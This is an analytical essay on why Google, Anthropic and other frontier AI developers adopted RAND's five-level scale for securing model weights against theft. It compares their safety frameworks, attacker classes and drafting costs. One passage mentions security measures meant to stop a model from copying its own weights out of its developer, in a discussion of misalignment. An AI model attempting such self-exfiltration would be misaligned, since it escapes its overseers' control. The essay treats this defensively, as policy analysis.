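# Why Frontier AI Developers Adopted RAND's Security Vocabulary

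## RAND's security levels and the policies that cite them

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, contains a five-level scale for how well a company protects its AI models from theft. The lowest level should keep out amateurs, and the highest should keep out the most capable states. Several frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, have since written the scale or some of its wording into their public safety policies. RAND had no power to make them do so, and the companies compete with one another and employ their own security teams.

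### Model weights and why theft matters

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. They hold its abilities, and anyone who loads them onto suitable computers can run the model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND thought an attacker might work that out from the weights.

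Theft also undoes most of what a developer does to keep a model safe. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. None of this restrains someone with a private copy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that whoever holds the weights may be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model. The developer also cannot recall the copy. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

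In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five-step scale from a model's weights to the techniques behind the model. They argue that some of these techniques are worth more than any single model because a thief can use them again in the next one. But a stolen technique only helps someone with the computers, data and engineers to exploit it, whereas stolen weights can be used at once. Weights are also easier to guard, because an engineer can memorise an architecture but not terabytes of numbers, and most people who work with the weights never need to read the whole file.

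### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to the protections they require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve that had appeared by December 2025. Eleven address the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protection, and eight give conditions for halting development.

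Google's framework links capability thresholds to security levels and response plans. A model reaches one of these thresholds when its use has sped up AI progress well beyond the historical rate. For such a model, Google recommends "security level 3", which corresponds to the third level of RAND's scale. Google tests its models for dangerous abilities before their first release and sets an alert level somewhat below the threshold. When a model reaches the alert level, Google assesses how close it is to the threshold and draws up a response plan. After a model crosses the threshold, Google will keep developing it only if its weights have the recommended level of security, or if Google judges their security adequate for another reason, such as that it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

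That last condition leaves a lot of room, more than Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to allow itself. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level of the scale, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

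Every framework of this kind needs a way to express how much protection is enough. RAND observed that the early ones often named the attackers a model should withstand but had not yet set out concrete plans for withstanding them. RAND designed its levels to align with those policies and offered them as a rough blueprint. Developers were already thinking in terms of attackers before RAND assigned numbers to them, and some of the later resemblance between the scale and the policies is therefore deliberate.

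### Attackers and levels

Sella Nevo and five co-authors built RAND's scale from the attacker's side. Drawing on published cases and on interviews with specialists, they listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, which they call attack vectors, and sorted them into nine categories. Four categories cover what most people would call hacking:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
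- breaking the access control system
- going round that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights

A fifth category covers attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation of the model on its answers. The remaining four are unusual routes into data and networks (eavesdropping, or reading the signals that equipment leaks), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. The attacks range from exploiting outdated software to a military takeover of the building. Some of the alarming ones are inexpensive, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

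Many of these vectors work independently, so spending on one category does not make up for a weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by an employee who takes a bribe.

The researchers then divided attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and prior access behind an operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection that should stop the class with the same number. The figures below are RAND's from 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them unchanged.

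| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Example attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee |
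| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A foreign intelligence agency |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest |

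The budget grows a millionfold from OC1 to OC5. OC4 and OC5 both involve states, but OC4 operations are routine, and RAND estimated that the top countries could each run more than a hundred of them a year. OC5 covers only such a country's few highest-priority operations.

OC3 is the odd class because it covers both criminal syndicates and unhappy employees, who have little in common. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The classes are points on a continuum, and RAND intended them for rough comparison.

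RAND also words the highest level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of the attackers its level covers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the attackers at that level.

### Goals and benchmarks

A level's security goal specifies which attackers should fail. Its security benchmark is the list of concrete measures RAND suggests for reaching that goal, which its researchers estimated to be about the minimum needed. People who cite "SL3" may mean either one, and a developer could meet one without meeting the other.

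RAND's goal for SL3 is a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The benchmark for meeting it is pages long and begins with every measure from SL1 and SL2, which amount to good industry practice applied without gaps. Those two levels don't address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A disgruntled researcher already has a password, a badge and a plausible reason to be near the weights, so better passwords and more guards at the door do little. The SL3 benchmark therefore limits access to the weights. The company keeps them in a central, restricted store on dedicated devices and cuts the number of people who may reach them. Those who still have access work through a software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive steps can require approval from more than one person. Staff and automated systems watch for unusual behaviour.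 The company also plants decoys for intruders and hires an elite outside team, with access to its designs and code, to test its defences as a real attacker would. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights, so that a single failure does not expose them. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight.

To decide which security measures belonged at which level, RAND's researchers worked with experts to score each attack vector from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation in each class was to succeed with it against an average technology company. They then placed measures against a vector in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher only for states, so a company aiming for SL3 can postpone the specific defences against those eight. The researchers then adjusted the lists over several rounds of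 comment, and a fair amount of judgement went into the result.

The higher levels rest on less certain judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3, where some wanted the bar slightly higher and others slightly lower. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also thought security was impossible unless the company cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

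RAND accepts that a company may reach a level's goal through measures other than the ones RAND lists. A company can also adopt the goal without the list. Google does this openly, explaining in a footnote that its levels follow RAND's "security goals and principles" and not the benchmarks. This makes a company's security much harder for outsiders to check. An auditor can find out whether a company has an insider threat programme, but few people outside the company have the evidence to predict whether a crime syndicate would fail to steal the weights.

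### RAND's caveats

RAND's own words support Google on this point. RAND wrote that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It published them to inform security teams' decisions, not to overrule them, and expected to correct them over time. RAND also declined to decide which level any particular model needs. The scale relates security measures to likely outcomes, and the developer or its regulator chooses which outcome to aim for.

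RAND did not present every level as attainable. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It estimated that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that organisations could already build such a centre with proven technology, but with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A public chatbot could hardly run under those limits, so the 2024 judgement probably still holds for ordinary commercial services.

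### A shared language, and a puzzle

RAND said it published fixed levels because of the need for "a shared language between AI developers and policymakers". General security frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had increasingly been asking each organisation to define its own requirements. RAND found that reasonable where a breach would mainly harm the company itself. But where a theft could harm the public, RAND was concerned that two companies could reach very different ideas of what robust security requires, and that policymakers would struggle to engage with either. RAND admitted that, with fixed levels, a company may attend to the list and neglect weaknesses specific to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restate the same aim in 2026 and rename the original levels "weight security levels" to distinguish them from the new ones for techniques.

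Several competing developers adopted RAND's scale, although each had a security team able to write its own. RAND's wish for a common vocabulary does not explain their choice. They could have used the general frameworks or their own terms, which some of them kept. RAND itself thought companies should develop their own threat models, since they know things about their systems that they cannot responsibly publish. Naming an outside scale also gives a company's critics a standard to measure it against.

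There are five main possible explanations. Citing a finished scale may simply be less work for a policy team than drafting one. The scale may serve as a focal point, an option that rivals choose because each expects the others to choose it, and so help them coordinate on security that none wants to pay for alone. RAND's name may make a company's promises more credible than the company's own wording would. Common terms may make security claims easier for regulators to read, compare and check. Or the cause may be institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike through outside pressure, imitation and shared professional training.

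All five could explain the same sentence in the same policy, but they do not all imply the same spending on security. Adoption is substantive if it leads the company to do security work that it would otherwise have done later or not at all. It is rhetorical if it changes little beyond the wording of a document. For example, if a developer cites SL3 and, because of it, reduces the number of employees who can access the weights, the adoption is substantive. If the developer had already made that reduction and only added RAND's label, the adoption is rhetorical, even if its security is good.

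## Which developers use RAND's terms, and how closely

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks. Three of them now cite RAND when describing how they protect model weights, but only Google and Anthropic use RAND's numbered levels. The other nine use their own terms, which range from close to RAND's to very different.

The twelve companies come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which quotes what each developer promises about the security of its weights. For three of them, the table below relies on newer documents: Google's framework of April 2026, Anthropic's policy of July 2026, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. For the other nine, the table gives their positions in December 2025, based on the passages METR quotes.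 Some may have revised their policies since, and any that cite RAND elsewhere in their policies, such as in a footnote, would belong higher in the table.

| Use of RAND's terms | Developer | How it describes security for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cites RAND's levels by number | Google | A recommended level, from 2+ to 4, for each capability threshold |
| | Anthropic | SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
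| Cites the RAND report as a source of measures | Magic | Hardened security and restricted internal access, with no level |
| Has its own numbered scale | G42 | Four levels, described mostly by the attackers they should stop |
| Describes attackers in similar words, without a level | Microsoft | Protection from most cybercrime groups and insiders for high-risk models |
| | xAI | Protection from a motivated non-state attacker |
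| Uses its own terms | OpenAI | Lists of practices, plus general security certifications |
| | Amazon | A detailed account of its cloud security |
| | Meta | Limits on who may reach the weights, by level of risk |
| | Cohere | Ordinary corporate security controls |
| | NVIDIA | Access for essential staff only |
| Does not address the security of weights | Naver | None |

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and Google both cite the RAND report but use largely different parts of it. Magic promises to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations once its models prove proficient at something dangerous. It will harden its security until theft is extremely difficult for non-state attackers and eventually for states, and it will restrict access inside the company. Google uses RAND's security levels but not its list of measures.

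G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, has a scale that looks like RAND's but assigns the numbers differently. At G42's level 2, even a state-sponsored organisation should be highly unlikely to succeed at theft, whereas RAND's SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional hacker. G42's top two levels are hard to tell apart, since both should withstand concerted attempts with state support. If anything, level 3 is broader, because G42 mentions algorithmic secrets at level 3 but only weights at level 4.

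Microsoft's phrase about cybercrime groups and insiders is close to RAND's goal for SL3. xAI's phrase, "a motivated non-state actor", resembles RAND's wording less closely. Security specialists have long distinguished between state and non-state attackers, so a company could easily arrive at that phrase without having read RAND. METR, which is not one of the companies, also uses similar wording. It introduces its chapter on weights with a range of attackers from opportunistic actors to top-priority state operations, which is nearly how RAND labels OC2 and OC5.

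Anthropic moved up the table during 2026. The version of its policy that METR compared, from May 2025, used Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). ASL-3 security should protect against most attempted thefts by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, and by state programmes that attack widely without a specific target. This standard resembles RAND's SL3, but it covers some state programmes, which SL3 does not. SL3 covers insiders in general, whereas Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025, partly because it thought few employees would be capable of such a theft.

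### What the dates rule out

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on May 17, thirteen days before RAND's final report. The framework has its own security scale, numbered 0 to 4, and gives the approximate RAND equivalent for every level above 0. Google DeepMind's staff must therefore have worked from an earlier version of RAND's levels, most likely the one in the 2023 interim report.

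| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | RAND publishes its interim report |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google's version 1.0 has its own scale, with rough RAND equivalents |
| May 30, 2024 | RAND publishes its final report |
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 replaces lists of safeguards with broader standards |
| February 4, 2025 | Google's version 2.0 drops its own scale and uses RAND's |
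| September 22, 2025 | Google's version 3.0 keeps RAND's levels |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0 |
| April 17, 2026 | Google's version 3.1 adds a level of its own, "2+" |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, without RAND's terms |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.4 recommends SL4 to the industry |

Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 probably dates from the February 2026 rewrite, because later entries in Anthropic's change log include no changes to its security recommendations.

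This order counts against the idea that developers cited RAND to save drafting work. By February 2025 Google had already drafted its own levels, which it then discarded. Anthropic had its own safety levels too. Amazon and xAI had capability thresholds but no graded scale of attackers, so they would have saved more work by borrowing one, but they didn't. A narrower version of the idea is still plausible for Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a review of the twelve frameworks written for the nonprofit SaferAI, points out that Anthropic had not defined what security its next level, ASL-4, would require. "RAND SL4" gave Anthropic a ready-made description of roughly that kind of protection.

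Legal compliance cannot explain Google's switch either. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both call for developers to explain how they protect their weights, but both were completed later in 2025. Google may still have been preparing for them, since the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024 and any large developer could expect questions from regulators.

Google seems to have been the first of the twelve developers to cite the levels by number, so it was probably not imitating a rival. Anthropic did so about a year later, and the dates don't show whether it copied Google or made the same choice independently.

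Coordination fits the dates better. In the main text of version 1.0, Google DeepMind gave the RAND equivalents without asking anything of other companies. In version 2.0, it adopted RAND's levels outright and warned that its own adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. The accompanying announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), described security as a collective-action problem and called for faster progress towards common industry standards. This is one company's account of itself, so it is weak evidence about motive.

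Google DeepMind wrote in the announcement that it had "drawn on wider research", but it did not name RAND. This is slight evidence against the theory that Google wanted to borrow RAND's reputation, because a company that mainly wanted that would presumably have named RAND in the text that most people would read.

### Google's mapping of thresholds to levels

Google has gone furthest in using RAND's levels. Version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework listed dangerous capabilities and security levels but left linking them to future work. Version 2.0 linked them, and Google revised the links in 2026.

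| Capability threshold | Level in 2025 (version 2.0) | Level in 2026 (version 3.1) | Google's reasoning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps actors with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Helps with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | 2+ | States might want the model, but defences may improve too, and stronger security would slow innovation |
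| Changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Not yet covered | 2+ | The harm would come slowly and society could defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | 3 | A thief could use the model to build stronger ones, though much of the speed-up would come from the systems around it |
| Can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field does the same | 4, if the whole field does the same | A thief with enough computers could quickly get far beyond every other threshold |

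Each level is the minimum Google thinks the whole field should apply to such a model. Google says its own security may often be higher.

The recommended security level depends on more than the strength of the likely thief. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in the model, and RAND's scale puts ordinary state operations at OC4. Google nevertheless recommends a level below SL3, because it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much to be justified. RAND left that choice to developers, so this is a legitimate use of the scale, but readers cannot infer from Google's level which attackers it is worried about.

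The switch to RAND's scale also changed what Google DeepMind's numbers meant. Level 2 originally corresponded to somewhere between RAND's third and fourth levels, but since 2025 it has corresponded to RAND's second. This did not reduce the security Google had promised, because Google had not assigned the old level 2 to any threshold. The old scale's highest level roughly matched RAND's fifth, where staff generally have no access to the weights, while the highest level Google now recommends is RAND's fourth. Anthropic does not recommend SL5 at any threshold either.

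Google created Level 2+, which is not in RAND's report, in April 2026 by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop more or less the same attackers, so Level 2+ is aimed at much of the SL3 threat under a lower number. This is slightly at odds with Google's reasoning for weapons, where it argues that the relevant actors probably could not carry out a theft in RAND's OC3 class, the class the extra measures seem to address. Google most likely wanted better protection for these models without promising everything that "SL3" might imply, so it modified the scale, which now matches RAND's a little less closely.

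In a footnote on AI research and misalignment, Google explains why it uses RAND's scale. Google writes that the scale was not specifically designed for this case but is currently "the most useful reference in this area". This modest endorsement suggests that Google's security staff chose the best fit available and would replace it if something better came along.

### Goals without benchmarks

Google has followed RAND's goals but left out its benchmarks since version 2.0, which explained this in the main text. By version 3.1 the explanation had moved to a footnote, which added that "security level N" refers to controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N".

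Google DeepMind's security levels were more concrete when it used its own scale. They listed locked-down storage for models, a verifiable record of how each model came to be, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging, and special chips that protect data during computation. Version 2.0 removed all of these from the levels. Adopting RAND's vocabulary therefore made Google's framework more specific about when stronger security should apply, but less specific about what that security would involve. Some of the detail returned in 2026. Google now says that level 3 may include measures to stop any one person from getting access alone, and that level 4 may include isolating the weights and strengthening data centres, though this wording does not commit it to any of them.

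Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024, when it replaced specific safeguards in its ASL-3 standard with broader requirements so that it could adapt more easily as its understanding improved. In its current policy, it calls lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. So when Google and Anthropic took up RAND's levels, both had been moving away from lists of measures and towards statements about which attackers should fail. RAND offered the kind of goals both companies were looking for, along with benchmarks that resembled the lists they were leaving behind.

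There is a decent case for this, since security research moves quickly and a list from 2024 could commit a company to outdated measures while it neglects better ones. But the frameworks provide little evidence that anyone has met the goals. Stelling and colleagues gave Google 75% for stating how secure its weights should be at each threshold, but only 25% for showing that its security measures would be good enough to meet those targets.

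In that assessment, Google scored 50% on whether it had set a measurable target for security, because it cites RAND's levels and links them to thresholds. Ten of the twelve companies scored zero. Google's score seems generous, since the figures in RAND's scale describe the attackers' budgets and numbers of people, and Google has not said how it would measure its success against such attackers.

### The developers that kept their own terms

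OpenAI is the most important exception. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds, High and Critical. METR quotes six groups of security practices that the policy requires for High models, including threat modelling, access management and auditing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but still linked to the 2025 policy.

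OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more relevant to why other developers chose RAND, because OpenAI wrote it specifically to satisfy regulators in California and Europe, and it doesn't use RAND's levels. This suggests that the levels aren't the natural language for such readers. The framework refers instead to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and to SOC 2, a type of audit that companies commonly show to business customers. It also describes particular protections, such as encrypting the weights and requiring more than one person to approve access. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO 27001 or report on its controls under SOC 2, but nobody issues certificates for RAND's SL3.

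OpenAI discloses a fair amount about its security measures but very little about which attackers they should stop. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for its stated security targets, the lowest score, and 40% for its description of its measures, the same as Anthropic.

Amazon also relies on outside standards. It names the encryption method it uses and says its key storage meets Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. So Amazon is willing to cite an outside numbered scale if its engineers and customers already use it. It scored 74% for its description of security measures, the highest of the twelve. Amazon sells cloud computing and had a developed security vocabulary well before RAND published one for AI, which may fully explain its choice of terms.

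Meta describes security in terms of who may access the weights, which is a small number of experts for a model at its critical level of risk and a core research team at the high level. At the critical level, it also promises protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". For moderate-risk models, its measures depend on how it plans to release them. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and a scale for preventing theft is of little use for weights that anyone can download. A developer evidently does not need RAND's terms to say how secure its weights should be, since Meta scored 75% for its stated security targets, the same as Google, and G42 scored 90% with a scale of its own.

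Citing RAND doesn't ensure much detail either. Magic, which cites RAND, scored 8% for its overall treatment of risk, against a median of 21%, although that category also covers protection against misuse and loss of control. All these scores are judgements about published documents, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match what a company does.

Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver are less informative about why developers choose RAND's terms, because METR found no capability thresholds in their frameworks and a graded security scale has little purpose without them. Of the nine developers that do have thresholds, two cite RAND's levels by number and Magic cites the report. G42, Microsoft and xAI also describe security by the attackers it should withstand, but don't mention RAND. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta mostly describe practices or access rules.

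So the convergence is limited. Six of the nine define security at least partly by attackers, as some developers did before RAND's final report. Only two companies use RAND's level numbers, and one of them has added a level of its own. None of the twelve developers has committed to RAND's full list of measures for any level. The two companies that use the numbers are large, however. Of the three developers usually ranked at the front of the field, Google and Anthropic cite RAND's levels and OpenAI does not.

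This is a problem for any explanation that applies equally to every developer. All nine could have saved time by citing RAND, and the larger ones face the same regulators, so if those were the only reasons, more of them would have adopted its terms. A good explanation has to show why Google and Anthropic in particular did. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, but both present SL4 as a level for the whole industry to reach, and neither promises to get there alone.

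## Citing a published scale costs less than drafting one

The simplest explanation for citing RAND is that it saves work. A developer with capability thresholds has to state how much protection each one requires. It can write its own scale of protection or cite an existing one, and it should cite when

*cost of citing + loss from imperfect fit < cost of drafting + cost of defending*

Citing a published scale and drafting a new one both create work for the people who write the policy and explain it to others. Once a company has written its own scale, the drafting is done whatever it does next. It should switch to RAND's scale only if citing it and dealing with the imperfect fit would take less work than continuing to defend and update its own. Google was in this position in February 2025.

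### The four costs

Drafting a scale as carefully as RAND did would be expensive. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and held workshops for experts to debate the scores for each attack. But a company can make do with a much simpler scale. Google's own 2024 scale fitted into one table, with a sentence or two on each of its five levels and a short list of measures. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model can easily afford that. Drafting costs should matter most to small developers, and Magic, a start-up, fits this prediction. However, the heaviest user of RAND's levels is Google, which could afford to write its own.

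Citing RAND's report takes little effort, and Google does it with a link and two page numbers. The report is free to read, and its copyright notice encourages links. Commercial reuse requires permission, so a company that wanted to copy RAND's full tables of measures into its policy might have to ask first. The main drawback of citing is that critics can compare a company with the published lists, and Google limits such comparisons by adopting only RAND's goals.

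Citing RAND's scale still left Google with some drafting to do, because the scale does not cover every attack Google wants to prevent. RAND studied the theft, copying and imitation of weights, and left out attacks that alter a model or poison its training data. Google also wants to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights, so when it created Level 2+, it included checks of the training data for tampering among its example measures, alongside dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

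RAND's scale fits Google's thresholds on AI research least well. The scale ranks human attackers by factors such as budget and staff, but Google's security measures for these thresholds should also stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company, and a model has neither. In a footnote about these thresholds, Google admits the mismatch but calls RAND's scale the most useful reference available. This footnote is the most direct evidence of Google's motive for using the scale.

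If citing a scale takes less work than drafting one, a company with nothing better to cite would accept an imperfect fit, as Google knowingly did. But the footnote compares RAND's scale with other references. Google does not claim that writing its own scale would have taken too much work, and by then it had already written one.

Defending a scale means explaining to each new reader why it has that many levels and why each level stops where it does. A developer that cites RAND can refer the reader to RAND's definitions, attack vectors and scores. It also benefits from RAND's reputation, but that is a separate explanation for adoption. Avoiding the work of defending a scale may have mattered to Google. Its 2024 table already gave rough RAND equivalents, so its staff were maintaining both a scale and a translation of it, and dropping the scale removed the need for both. The saved effort was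 probably modest, but Google had already drafted its scale, so only the effort of defending it could still have influenced the company in 2025.

### Why older standards were poor substitutes

Companies had plenty of security standards to cite before 2024, including well-known ones such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The Cybersecurity Framework describes results that an organisation should achieve, such as detecting intrusions and recovering from them, and lets the organisation decide how far to go. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls, which NIST sorts into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a breach would cause. ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which OpenAI cites, cover a company's security management and controls.

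None of these ranks protection by the attacker it should stop, which is what a capability threshold needs. Suppose a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer has to work out who might steal the model for that purpose and state which of them its defences should keep out. An ISO 27001 certificate doesn't show which attackers a company can stop, since a company that can stop only petty criminals may hold the same certificate as one that can stop foreign spies.

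RAND included several older standards in its security levels. The SL3 benchmark includes NIST's SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information held by contractors. The SL4 benchmark includes FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services, and the SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material. A developer that cites RAND can therefore use its existing certifications as evidence that it meets part of a level.

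One older scale did rank protection by attacker. ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, has security levels from SL1, for accidental misuse, to SL4, for sophisticated and highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. RAND mentions the series as an example of a narrower standard that favours concreteness over flexibility. It is designed to keep factories and power plants running safely, so a developer would have had to adapt it to the theft of a very large file. It also has no separate level for a state's top-priority operations. Anthropic's safety levels, public since 2023, were another option, but a rival that cited them would have tied its policy to a competitor's revisions.

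RAND's scale was therefore the best fit among the published options, at least for a developer that wanted to describe security by the kind of attacker it could stop. A developer can also do without such a scale, as OpenAI does by attaching lists of security practices to its thresholds.

### Microsoft's borrowed wording

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's document, lists SP 800-53, SOC 2 and the RAND report together as best practices. Microsoft also took some of its wording from RAND. The phrases below appear in both the 2026 version and the first version, from February 2025.

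| Subject | RAND (2024) | Microsoft (2025 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant defences | "multiple layers of security controls that provide redundancy in case some controls fail" | The same 13 words |
| Simulated attacks | Outside testing that "reasonably simulates relevant threat actors" | Testing to "reasonably simulate relevant threat actors", by outsiders "where appropriate" |
| Limits on data leaving | "physical bandwidth limitations between devices or networks containing weights and the outside world" | The same 13 words |
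| Attackers to stop | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" |

Two identical runs of 13 words are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The wording on redundant defences, simulated attacks and bandwidth comes from the recommendations in RAND's summary, which a busy policy writer would read first. RAND recommends bandwidth limits, which slow down anyone trying to copy the weights out, as preparation for the most capable attackers, and Microsoft sensibly reserves them for models at its critical level of risk. But Microsoft's examples leave out other items from the same summary, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems and using confidential computing, which protects data during processing with special hardware.

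This comparison could help separate two explanations, convenience and prestige. A company that copies text without credit saves drafting time but gains no prestige from the source, so uncredited copying would point to convenience. Microsoft, however, does give credit. Its 2025 version lists the RAND report by title, though it omits RAND's name and doesn't put the shared phrases in quotation marks. The 2026 version adds that Microsoft uses "the RAND security level framework as a benchmark" for protecting unreleased weights and critical infrastructure, but doesn't specify a level. Microsoft therefore belongs with Magic in the comparison of the twelve developers, so four of them cite RAND, not three.

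Microsoft's 2025 framework used RAND's wording but gave its name little prominence, so convenience is the better explanation for that version. The reason for the 2026 credit is less clear. According to Microsoft's change log, the company updated the framework after the EU finalised its Code of Practice and California and New York passed frontier AI laws, so it may have had regulators in mind.

Microsoft's use of Google's wording is better evidence that developers borrow published language for convenience. Microsoft expects critical-risk models to need "high-trust developer environments", such as hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging. Google used nearly the same words in May 2024 to describe level 3 of its scale. Both companies also refer to "access control list hygiene", which means updating the list of who may access what.

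Microsoft doesn't credit Google for this language. It cites practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body both companies belong to, and the two may have drawn on a common source. Still, a company gains no prestige from a rival's wording if it doesn't name the rival, so Microsoft most likely reused the language to save effort. This supports saving effort as the explanation for shared phrases, but it is weaker evidence about why a company would adopt a whole numbered scale.

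### METR's ready-made policies

METR has further reduced the work of drafting by publishing policies that developers can copy. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are still behind the most capable ones. It has blanks for test scores and for the names of the responsible committee and auditor, but METR has already written much of the security wording. Under the template, a model that could assist with chemical or biological weapons needs protection from theft by "most cybercrime organizations or insider threats". A footnote directs developers to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5.

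Microsoft's phrase about attackers is about as close to METR's template as to RAND's report. Microsoft's document and the template also share language on testing, including the advice to try "a multi-agent setup" and to connect the model to whatever tools and plugins will maximise its performance. The template is undated, so it isn't clear who borrowed from whom, or whether both used an older text.

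METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a longer template, written as the policy of an imaginary developer that wants to follow the EU's Code of Practice. METR released it into the public domain. In the August 2025 version, the developer promises to meet "the RAND SL3 security goal" before it develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. It makes similar promises for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons or greatly speed up AI research. METR suggests taking the specific measures from RAND, NIST and other industry standards. In an earlier METR draft, SL3 was the minimum for the whole policy.

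METR warns that the template's protections may be insufficient for the risks they address. Its November 2025 revision adds California's law and colour-codes the clauses by legal source. In that revision, METR says it does not consider the text state of the art and would not recommend it in the absence of regulation.

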